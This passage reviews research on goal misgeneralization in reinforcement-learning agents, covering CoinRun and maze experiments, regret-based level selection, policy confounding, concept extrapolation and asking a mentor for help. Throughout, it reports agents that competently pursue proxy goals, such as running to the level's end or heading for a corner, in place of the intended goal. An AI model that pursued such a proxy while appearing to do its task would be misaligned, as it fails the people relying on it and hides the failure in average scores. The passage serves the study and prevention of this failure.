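The ε/α bound does not explain why 2% worked so well. Suppose training leaves a CoinRun agent 1.5% short of the best possible return. Then ε is 0.015, and with α = 0.02 the bound allows a regret of 0.75 on the moved-coin levels, so an agent that mostly ignored moved coins could still reach that average return. Langosco and colleagues' agents mostly did not ignore them, perhaps because a coin is easy to recognise and going to it is easy to learn once ignoring it sometimes reduces reward.

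Designers can also change how far the goal moves during training. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. They then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Larger regions led to better results, but the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

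This is less surprising if the proxy can change along with the levels. Once the cheese moves around within a small region in the upper right, an agent that goes to the exact corner loses some reward, but one that searches that region loses hardly any. Adding more mazes of the same kind cannot help, because the share of levels that penalise searching the upper right is still about zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a similar test in their own maze task, confining the moved cheese to a square of varying size around the top-left corner. Agents trained with domain randomization scored poorly at every size when tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with methods that select high-regret levels avoided the wrong goal in some cases.

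CoinRun seems to need much less range. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent on levels with the coin somewhere in the rightmost 20%, and it learned to collect coins wherever they were. The project's website shows cherry-picked videos of the agent and links to randomly selected ones. CoinRun may need less range because it scrolls as the agent moves, so a coin in the middle of a level looks much like one near the end. In a maze that the agent sees whole, cheese in the lower left appears in a part of the image where the network has never seen any.

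The most systematic sweep covers three small maze tasks in which the agent is a mouse. For each task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote two level generators, one producing almost entirely non-distinguishing levels and the other mostly distinguishing ones. They trained agents on mixtures in which the second generator supplied between 0.001% and 10% of the levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Training lasted 200 million steps (400 million for keys and chests), and they then tested the agents on 256 levels from the second generator. The last column gives the approximate share of training levels from that generator at which domain randomization stopped producing agents with the wrong goal.

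| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

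Below these shares, the agents still did well on the ordinary levels. On the distinguishing levels, they scored well on the proxy goal by reaching the corner or the dish, or by hoarding keys.

If 1% of the levels in the corner task were distinguishing levels, a mouse that always headed for the corner would lose at most about 0.01 of its average return. Someone watching the training curve could easily mistake this loss for ordinary imperfection, because the average does not show that all the missing reward comes from one kind of level.

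If ε is the problem, longer training should help by bringing the agent closer to the optimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in the dish task, training with domain randomization for up to 1.5 billion steps over three runs. When 0.1% of levels distinguished the goals, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. With smaller shares, the extra training helped little, and even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

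The total number of distinguishing levels may explain much of why longer runs need a smaller share of them. A run of 1.5 billion steps at 0.1% contains as many as a run of 200 million steps at 0.75%, which is close to the 1% that the shorter runs needed. When designers can generate more distinguishing levels, adding them through extra training takes more compute than necessary.

### Why one threshold does not transfer

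These results don't establish a single share of goal-distinguishing levels that a designer could use for a new task. In CoinRun, 2% made a large difference, but in the corner task domain randomization needed much more than 2%. The 1% figure for the dish task depends partly on a design choice unrelated to the levels.

The mouse's input is a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the cheese on one grid and the dish on six identical grids, to bias the network towards the dish and make the wrong goal show up clearly. When the dish had only one grid, domain randomization was fairly robust even with small shares of distinguishing levels. Adding grids made it much more likely to fail. The mazes, the reward and the two goals stayed the same, so the amount of data required depended on how the goals appeared in the input.

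A threshold measured in one task therefore reflects the network's inductive bias as well as the training set. The bound depends only on ε and α, so it doesn't account for that bias. A very small share of distinguishing levels may be enough when the proxy is no easier to learn than the intended goal, as with the single-grid dish. If the proxy is easier, the network may learn it early and abandon it only when the lost reward becomes large.

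The reward an agent loses by following the proxy also differs between tasks. In the dish task, reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first gets nothing. In the corner task, the episode continues after the mouse reaches the corner, and it can still find the cheese before the 128-step limit. Collecting too many keys may only delay the reward. In CoinRun, some randomly placed coins land on the path of an agent running right, so this proxy loses reward in only some of the levels with a moved coin.

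A hard task is also likely to leave a larger ε at the end of training, and the bound then requires a larger α for the same protection. A share that is large enough in a simple simulation may therefore be too small in a complicated one.

The way the training algorithm gathers data may matter too. The mouse agents trained on 256 mazes in parallel. At a share of 10%, each batch contains about 26 distinguishing mazes. At 1% it contains two or three, and at 0.1% roughly one batch in four contains one. When a batch contains none, the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the intended goal to the proxy. At the same share, smaller batches would more often contain none, so an algorithm that uses them might need a different share.

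Designers can instead measure the threshold for their own task and network by training agents with several shares of distinguishing levels and scoring them separately on those levels. This only works for the proxies they have listed.

### Varied levels can still produce narrow experience

An agent learns from the states it visits, and it may never reach the part of a level where two goals call for different actions. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) reflects this in its definition of the goals compatible with training, which depends only on how the trained agent acts in the states visited during training.

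Suppose an agent in the corridor has learned to go right and moves left only 5% of the time. It reaches the left end only if it moves left twice, which happens in one episode in 400. If 2% of the levels have the coin there, the agent collects a moved coin about once in 20,000 episodes. In all the other moved-coin episodes it earns nothing, so it gets no hint that going left would have earned a reward. The agent therefore rarely experiences the difference between the goals, even though the training set contains plenty of levels that distinguish them.

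Shah and colleagues found a related effect in a grid game where the agent collects apples for reward, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes and tested it on 200-step ones. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so going for shields is a good strategy. Later, the agent has often destroyed all the monsters and shields are useless, but the agent trained on short episodes kept collecting them at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The first agent needed longer episodes to see what happens after the monsters are gone.

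In another of their games, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. Early in training, it rarely manages to chop one, so it nearly always sees about ten trees and gains from chopping faster. Once it becomes competent, it clears most of the forests, which puts it in situations its earlier training had not covered. Its reward then stays near zero for a long time before it learns to leave some trees standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent wiped out the trees for good.

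An agent's habits can also create a proxy that the designers never put into the levels. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In its main example, an agent at the left of a maze sees a green or a purple signal, then has to walk to the goal of the same colour at the far right. The correct goal gives a reward of 1, the wrong goal gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent can remember the signal, which it sees only at the start.

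An efficient agent goes up straight away after a green signal and down after a purple one, taking a separate path to each goal. From then on, its location shows which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still choose correctly every time. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made their agents slip from one path to the other, and the agents could no longer choose the correct goal.

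They define the effect by comparing what an agent observes with what would happen if someone intervened. Let Φ(s) be the features of state s that the agent uses, and R^π the reward it gets for action a while following policy π. The policy confounds those features if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch holds for the next state. The "do" means setting the features directly and considering every state that shares them, including states the policy never visits. An agent that follows the best policy and finds itself at the green goal always earns 1. An agent that someone has placed there earns 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

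Here the agent's own behaviour makes location and signal coincide, even though training includes both signals and the agent does the task perfectly. In CoinRun, the designers caused the overlap by putting the coin at the right-hand end. The agent's ε can be zero, but the bound gives no protection once something pushes the agent off its path. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish such shortcuts, which lie in the policy, from goal misgeneralization, where the agent acts as if it had a different reward. In the maze the result looks much the same, because the agent walks competently to the wrong goal.

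Suau and colleagues trained agents on this maze and two other small ones with two algorithms, averaging results over 10 runs. PPO, an actor-critic method, learns only from experience collected with its current policy. Its agents at first improved in both the original and altered mazes, then got worse in the altered ones as they settled on a single route. DQN also learns from a store of past experience, and its agents kept doing well in both versions when the store was large enough. With a store of 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, they also got worse in the altered version of the signal maze. So more training helped the mouse agents slightly in the dish task, but it made the PPO agents worse in the altered mazes once they had stopped exploring.

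*Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up paper, lists five studies that report evidence of policy confounding. In the earlier ones, agents relied on timers, body postures or their own previous actions to tell how far they had got in an episode. Suau and colleagues experimented only on simple grids, which leaves open how common the problem is in realistic tasks.

Random exploration helps in some cases. When Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones, its performance in the icy maze stopped declining, and DQN coped with a small replay buffer if it kept acting randomly 10% of the time. They also cite Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2022), who used exploration to improve generalization to unseen environments. But exploring can be dangerous outside a simulator, and too much randomness changes which policy is best.

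Random actions were not enough in another of their mazes, a corridor with a key near the start and a door at the end. The agent always started beside the key in training, so it always had the key by the time it neared the door, and it learned to infer this from its position. It failed when it started near the door instead. Random actions did not prevent this because they seldom take an agent most of the way down the corridor without it picking up the key. Starting some training episodes near the door would be a more direct remedy, but the designers would first have to realise that the starting position mattered.

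## Finding such levels when the wrong goal is not known in advance

Designers can deliberately add distinguishing levels only for proxies they have thought of, but they can notice that an agent does badly in a level without knowing the proxy. An agent that competently pursues a proxy does well where the proxy and the intended goal agree and loses reward where they conflict, so its regret is high in the levels that distinguish the two goals.

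In the corridor, an agent that always goes right has a regret of 1 on the moved-coin level and 0 on the standard and decoy levels, while an agent that seeks yellow things has a regret of 1 only on the decoy level. Ranking the levels by regret therefore puts the level that exposes each agent's wrong goal at the top, even if nobody has listed either proxy.

High regret can come from a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. An agent that cannot jump wide gaps, for example, has high regret in levels where a better player could cross them. Selecting levels by regret therefore picks out both kinds of failure, but this does little harm because the agent needs training on both.

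### Minimax regret

Let Λ be any distribution over the available levels, and write G(π; Λ) for the average regret of policy π on levels drawn from Λ. The minimax regret criterion, which Leonard Savage described in 1951, picks the policy whose regret is smallest under the distribution that is worst for it:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

Training for this criterion pits the agent against an adversary, an algorithm that chooses levels to maximize the agent's regret. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary can move the coin to raise the agent's regret, and it keeps doing so until the agent learns to go after the coin.

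Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible. Such a policy earns within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever mix of the available levels deployment contains. The proof fits on one line:

G(π; Λ_deploy) ≤ max_Λ G(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G(π′; Λ) + ε = ε

The first step holds because the adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution itself. The second step is the assumption about training. The last step holds because a policy that sees the whole level can act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.

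The proof uses neither the proxy goal nor the share of distinguishing levels. An agent that always goes right has a worst-case regret of 1 as long as the adversary can choose a level with a moved coin, so it fails the minimax criterion no matter how rarely the generator produces such levels.

The same ε is much harder to reach here than in domain randomization, though, because it limits the agent's loss on the worst level the adversary can find, not just its average loss. The difficulty therefore moves from choosing the training mix to carrying out the training, and the theorem doesn't show that any algorithm will succeed.

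Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that if the adversary falls short of the highest regret, the shortfall is added to the bound. They further prove that any policy that comes within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must satisfy the minimax regret criterion. Designers who want protection against all shifts within a set of levels therefore need a policy that meets this criterion, even if they find it by another training method.

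### Why the worst-case return is a poor substitute

Having the adversary look for levels where the agent's return is low allows goal misgeneralization, although it avoids having to know the best possible return. Suppose walls block both ends of the corridor in some levels. Every policy earns 0 there, so an adversary that minimises return will choose those levels. An agent that always goes right does as well on them as any other, so it already achieves the best possible worst-case return, and training does not penalise it for missing coins elsewhere. A regret-based adversary ignores the blocked levels because the best possible return there is also 0.

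Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this and tested it on their mouse tasks, using the same level-selection algorithms but choosing levels for low return instead of high regret. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. In the corner task, for most training mixtures, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels the adversary kept, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels. The researchers suspect that the agents rarely earned reward and so had nothing to learn from.

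### Searching by replaying and editing levels

Researchers call the general approach regret-based unsupervised environment design. An early version, PAIRED, trains a level-generating network and a second agent alongside the main agent, and uses the difference between the two agents' returns as the regret. The generator adapts slowly, and in a car-racing game it often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the second agent.

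Those observations come from Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, a 2021 paper that developed an alternative called robust prioritized level replay. It generates levels at random and keeps the ones where the agent's regret is highest, in a store called the buffer. Each cycle of the algorithm does one of two things, chosen at random:

1. It generates a batch of new levels and has the agent play them without learning from them. It estimates the agent's regret on each and adds the high-regret levels to the buffer, pushing out those with lower regret.
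2. It draws a batch of levels from the buffer, favouring those with high regret. The agent plays them and learns from the experience, and the algorithm updates their regret estimates.

An earlier form of the method also trained the agent on the new, random levels. Jiang and colleagues showed that this weakens the guarantee, because random levels favour policies that do well on average. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share *r* of the training comes from random levels, then once training has settled, the agent's worst-case regret may be up to 2*r* above the lowest achievable. With half the training on random levels, this gap could be as large as 1, and the guarantee is empty because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. Training only on replayed levels removes the 2*r* term. In their experiments, it also made agents better at unfamiliar mazes and at tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits.

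Searching this way lets the agent learn repeatedly from levels that it would otherwise see once. In the mouse experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used batches of 256 levels and a buffer of 4,096, and generated two batches on average for every one they trained on. They therefore generated about 3.1 million levels over 200 million training steps. If only 0.001% of these distinguish the goals, the algorithm encounters about 31 such levels and can replay them while regret on them stays high. Domain randomization would train on about 16 such levels, once each, among 1.6 million others. The search roughly doubled the computing time, from 40 to 80 minutes per run in the two cheese tasks.

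A third algorithm, ACCEL, adds an editing step to prioritized level replay. After each training batch, it makes small random changes to the levels the agent has just trained on, estimates the agent's regret on the results and keeps those with high regret. In the corner task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 12 edits to each level, each adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In their main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese, so they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variations of a distinguishing level, which might then take up more of the buffer.

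### Estimating regret when the best score is unknown

Both algorithms need the best return that any policy could achieve in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute it in the mouse tasks. For each maze with keys and chests, they went through 21,600 possible orders of collecting them. They use the resulting measure, which they call the oracle estimator, to represent better regret estimates than are available in practice.

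Their practical alternative, the max-latest estimator, replaces the best possible return with the highest return that the agent has ever achieved in that level:

estimated regret = highest return so far − average return of the current policy

This estimate can miss the levels that matter most. If an agent has always gone right in the corridor, it has never scored in the moved-coin level. Its highest and current returns there are both 0, so its estimated regret is also 0, the same as for a level whose coin cannot be reached. The estimate rises to nearly 1 only when the agent goes left by accident and finds the coin. The estimator therefore depends on accidental successes, which become rarer as the agent pursues the wrong goal more consistently.

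Jiang and colleagues use a similar estimator and a second one that relies on the critic. The second averages, over the steps of an episode, how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted, counting worse outcomes as zero. They warn that this estimate is highly biased, because the predictions depend on the agent's current policy, which may be poor. It could also miss a wrong goal. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were high at the right-hand end with or without a coin, so an agent that runs past the coin ends up with less than predicted, and the estimator counts that shortfall as zero.

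### How well the search works

In the mouse tasks, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the four combinations of the two algorithms and two estimators with domain randomization. Distinguishing levels made up a larger share of the levels the agents trained on than of the levels the generator produced in every setting except the keys-and-chests task with the max-latest estimator.

This was often enough to prevent the wrong goal. In the corner task, domain randomization needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing, while all four combinations worked with 1% and some with less. ACCEL with the oracle estimator did best, avoiding the wrong goal in all three tasks at every share above zero tested, down to 0.001%. Prioritized level replay with the max-latest estimator was the least robust overall. As distinguishing levels became rarer, the search found fewer of them to replay, and each method failed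 below some share.

Regret-based selection also worked better than domain randomization when the network was biased towards the proxy. Making the dish more prominent in the mouse's input weakened domain randomization but had little effect on the regret-based methods. They raised the share of distinguishing levels by about the same amount however prominent the dish was. No single share of distinguishing levels works for every task and network, and regret-based selection partly solves this problem because it can keep replaying those levels until the agent's regret falls.

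In the keys-and-chests task, however, domain randomization did better than ACCEL with the max-latest estimator. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance. Its best past score is therefore far below what is possible, which makes the estimated regret too low. ACCEL did even worse than prioritized level replay with the same estimator, probably because editing lets it fill the buffer with more of the levels that the estimator wrongly scores highly. ACCEL solved the same task with the oracle estimator, so the problem was the regret estimate.

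The best results therefore depend on information that designers of realistic tasks will rarely have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate network to estimate the best return, as PAIRED does, or using the critic's predictions. Neither estimate would be reliable if the network producing it had learned the same proxy as the agent.

### Reaching the right levels and scoring them correctly

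The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. When the generator in the mouse tasks produced no distinguishing levels, the standard search could not find any, and its edits could not create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried ACCEL with other kinds of edit. The table describes these edits for the corner task, where α is the share of the generator's levels that are distinguishing.

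| Kind of edit | Effect on the cheese | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Never moves it | Better than the two restricted kinds below |
| Always redrawn | Placed at random with probability α, otherwise put in the corner | Worse than standard, because most edited levels become ordinary again |
| Sometimes redrawn | Same as above, but for only about 65% of edited levels | Between the two |
| Unrestricted | Always placed at random | Filled the buffer with distinguishing levels even when α was 0 |

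With unrestricted edits, ACCEL could prevent the wrong goal with both estimators, even though the generator never produced a level that penalised it. The designers did not have to identify heading for the corner as the proxy, but they did have to allow edits that moved the cheese. Designers still need to decide which features of a level can vary, and a wrong goal survives if it depends on a feature they left fixed. For example, if coins in the corridor are always yellow and no edit can change their colour, the search will never produce the decoy level.

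Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the algorithm identifies them. They expect simulators and learned models of the world to provide a very wide range of situations, but acknowledge that other methods may be necessary if no level available before deployment is distinguishing.

A search for high regret may depend especially heavily on their other assumption, that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. If the reward mistakenly counts the yellow decoy as a coin, an agent that correctly goes to the red coin has a measured regret of 1. The adversary will then select that level repeatedly, training the agent to prefer the decoy. Domain randomization would include the faulty level only as often as the generator produced it.

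### When the adversary gets stuck

Minimax regret has another weakness when the agent cannot see the whole level. If the coin may be at either end of the corridor, the agent from the earlier example, which sees only the neighbouring cells, minimizes its worst-case regret by choosing a direction at random. Its regret is then 0.5 wherever the coin is. If some levels also have an arrow next to the starting position that points towards the coin, an agent that follows the arrow has no regret in those levels. An agent that ignores the arrow and still chooses at random has a regret of 0.5, the same as in levels without arrows. Both agents satisfy the minimax criterion, and the adversary cannot increase regret by selecting levels with arrows.

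Once the agent reaches the smallest achievable worst-case regret, the adversary samples only levels where regret cannot fall further, even if the agent could still improve on others. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls this stagnation. In the version of Theorem 2 for agents with limited sight, stagnation adds a term g to the bound, equal to the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the smallest achievable regret in deployment. If every deployment level has an arrow, g is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the agent may lose half the available return.

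Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. Policies that satisfy it minimize worst-case regret and also act sensibly in levels where that goal doesn't determine what to do. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, produces such a policy if training converges. In their experiments, learning stopped early with an ordinary minimax regret adversary but continued with ReMiDi. The mouse agents see the whole maze, so this problem doesn't explain their failures, but it would affect a robot with a limited view.

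### Learning from levels without rewards

Designers may be able to put an agent in distinguishing levels but have no reward signal there. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a method for this case, concept extrapolation, in *CoinRun*. It looks for reward functions that fit the rewards seen in training but disagree about the new levels.

They first trained an ordinary agent as Langosco and colleagues had done, with the coin always at the right-hand end. An agent using their algorithm, ACE, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward. It moved mainly to the right and recorded the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

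The researchers tested two ways of using the candidates. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. For the other agent, a person chose the correct candidate after seeing one picture typical of a high score under each. This agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The researchers tested all the agents on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins and compared them with a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right.

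| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose one | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent beat the simple program by less than 4 percentage points, and that margin may reflect only its better handling of monsters and lava. The ACE agent with one human choice beat the simple program by 16 points. The ACE agent also turned back for a coin it had passed, in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall.

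The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle to solve goal misgeneralization. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how often the agent died and how often it went past the coin, so some of these misses may reflect a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. They developed the method at Aligned AI, a company that keeps the algorithm proprietary, and tested it in a single game where the two candidate goals were easy to tell apart in an image.

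Averaging the candidates also works only when the agent can satisfy both. In CoinRun, it can collect the coin and then keep going right, but in the corridor with the coin on the left, it has time to reach only one end, and the average does not favor the coin.

The 50 levels still had to include moved coins for the candidates to disagree. Concept extrapolation therefore needs levels that distinguish the candidates, but it does not need rewards on those levels.

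### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

If designers cannot reach distinguishing levels before deployment, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained a "weak" agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and an "expert" agent with randomly placed coins. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

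The first set of triggers relied on the weak agent's uncertainty. For example, an agent might ask for help whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold set from its behaviour in training. All five versions did better than the agent without help, even when it asked very rarely, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall. It rarely asked when it passed the coin, which was the only thing that differed from training.

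Trinh and colleagues then trained an anomaly detector on what the weak agent saw in the training levels and had the agent ask for help when an observation looked unusual. This worked better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But an agent that asked at random times did significantly better than the uncertainty-based methods and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Asking at random spreads the requests through the level, so the expert often takes over before the agent has passed the coin.

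The random control changes how much we can conclude from the improvement. In its 2024 announcement of the paper *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley answers "mostly yes" to whether asking for help mitigates the problem, but notes substantial weaknesses in current methods. Handing some decisions to an expert helped, but the experiments don't show that the agent could recognise when its goal was wrong.

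To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more controllers directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should act. This would be impossible in a real deployment. Both did much better than all the other methods, and better than the expert playing alone. The controller that received the game image gave control to the expert in 11.4% of steps with a visible coin and in none without. The controller that received only the weak agent's internal features did so in 6.1% of steps with a visible coin and 13.4% without, mainly near ledges, where a jump might carry the agent over a coin.

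Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin, which would explain why methods relying on those features failed to detect when it was in the wrong place. This fits the earlier finding that the critic's estimates in CoinRun did not depend on whether a coin was visible. Training does little to make a network represent an object whose position never matters. An agent is therefore least able to detect that its goal is wrong when training did not distinguish that goal from the intended one.

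The same four researchers extended this work in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). They compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control and when to take it back, evaluating more than 2,600 policies across 19 environments that included grid mazes, video games and robot manipulation. No method was consistently best, and all of them performed substantially worse than a controller trained on the test conditions.

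In Danesh and colleagues' setup, the agent cannot practise with the expert beforehand. To choose among the methods, they instead use the trained agent as a stand-in for the expert and pair it with a weaker version trained on fewer tasks. The weaker version imitates an agent that lacks skill in unfamiliar levels, but it may be a poor imitation of an agent with the wrong goal. An agent trained on few levels tends to get stuck or die, whereas the CoinRun agent ran confidently past the coin.

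Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study the problem theoretically, in settings where some errors are irreparable. At each step t, the agent receives an input x_t and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Let μ(x_t, y_t) be the chance that action y_t avoids a catastrophe, and π^m the mentor's policy. The agent should do nearly as well as the mentor, so that the following gap shrinks to zero:

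R_T = E[log Π_t μ(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − log Π_t μ(x_t, y_t)]

The agent cannot ask the mentor about every input, so the theory assumes that an action the mentor calls safe for one input is probably also safe for similar inputs. Whether this holds depends on how the agent measures similarity. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle looks almost the same as one with the coin at the end, because the coin takes up few pixels. If the agent compares levels using features that leave out the coin, the mentor's advice to keep running in one level will seem to apply in the other.

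## Predicting the learned goal when the levels do not decide it

A training set may lack levels that separate the intended goal from a rival because nobody thought of the rival, or because the search never produced such a level. Lemma 1 establishes only that an agent trained on this set could learn the wrong goal. Which goal it learns depends on inductive bias, which researchers have studied by training many agents on the same ambiguous task and recording what they choose afterwards.

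### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line. Later, given a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and found that the agent often could not see the line. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Some of the 89% may therefore reflect which object was visible rather than a preference for colour over shape.

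Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the maze environment, with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. This cut a training run from 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, which let them train more than 1,000 agents. Within each group, the agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 new levels containing two objects. An agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

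Of the first 100 agents trained on a yellow line, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most navigated as well as before. Testing with a red line had made the agents look much more alike than they were.

The explanation is that the agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line shows up in two of the grids and the agent can learn to find it through either. An agent that relies on the red grid has trouble seeing a green line, so it goes to the gem, while one that relies on the green grid can see both. The background textures also favour some colours over others, which would explain why the red line attracted fewer agents than the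 green one. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds, that difference largely disappeared. Given a red line and a green line, the new agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference.

If the choice of grid explains the preference for the gem, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, but the relationship accounted for only 56% of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape. Agents trained on a red line against a black background also gave an unexplained result. That line appears in only one grid, so they should have had no choice of grid, but when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each.

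Rare seeds can produce unusual goals. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If the true rate is about 1 in 500, designers who retrained their agent ten times would have a 98% chance of missing this behaviour. They would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which would take about 1,000 GPU hours even in these tiny mazes.

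### Why another experiment favoured shape

Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour did. They trained agents on 12 goals, which were crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings in black, red or blue. To measure how much an agent valued a feature, they averaged its preference scores over all objects with that feature. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. The maze walls were also black, which may have made black a poor cue for finding the goal.

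The designs differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training goal | Yellow line | Mostly a yellow or white line | One of 12 objects |
| Maze size in cells | 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 | 5 by 5 | 8 by 8 |
| Image size in pixels | 64 by 64 | 64 by 64 | 128 by 128 |
| Convolutional layers | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Agents per training setup | Several | 100 or 512 | 1 |

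Image size probably explains part of the disagreement with Langosco and colleagues. In their largest mazes the line covered at most a few pixels, which left little shape to learn, while in Brown and Young's mazes every object filled a 16-by-16-pixel cell. But colour channels still mattered in the 5-by-5 mazes, where objects were nearly as large, so image size cannot explain all of the disagreement.

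The choice of objects probably matters too. Brown and Young's agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while their agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. If two shapes can differ this much, we can learn little about shape in general from an experiment with only a line and a gem. Yellow is also unusual because it shares a grid with both red and green, so changing the goal from yellow to red or green removes only part of the signal.

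The networks differ as well, and nobody has changed these factors one at a time. Designers therefore cannot assume that networks prefer colour over shape, or the reverse. They would have to test their own network on their own objects, with several seeds. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each setup, so their averages over many setups are more reliable than the behaviour of any single agent.

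### Early goals survive later training

Brown and Young also studied agents trained on one goal and then another. They trained 12 agents for 3 million steps, one on each object. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object, which gave 96 two-stage agents.

To find out what each agent preferred, they put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on. That makes 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. The score that Brown and Young fitted to each object works like a chess rating, in that the probability of choosing object A over object B is

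P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

These are the scores that correctly predicted about 90% of the pairs left out of the fit (89.73%, not counting near-ties).

An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross valued crosses but kept strong preferences for blue things and diamonds, so it was not simply pursuing its most recent goal. The same pattern appeared across the two-stage agents. Those trained on a wider range of features also pursued more kinds of object.

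When the two goals shared a feature, the first goal also limited what the agent learned from the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, but it valued red more. This is probably because an agent already seeking red things earns the reward on red crosses from the start, so training teaches it little about their shape. In some of the training curves, reward did not drop when the goal changed to an object with a feature the agent already pursued, which fits this explanation.

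When the goals shared a feature, crosses often had much less influence if they came second than if they came first. Without a shared feature, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

However, the second stage of training never penalised these preferences. In the mazes used for these comparisons, the agent trained with only one object present, and valuing blue doesn't reduce the agent's reward when nothing in the maze is blue. The results show that a wrong goal can last through later training that doesn't penalise it, but not how well it would last through training that does.
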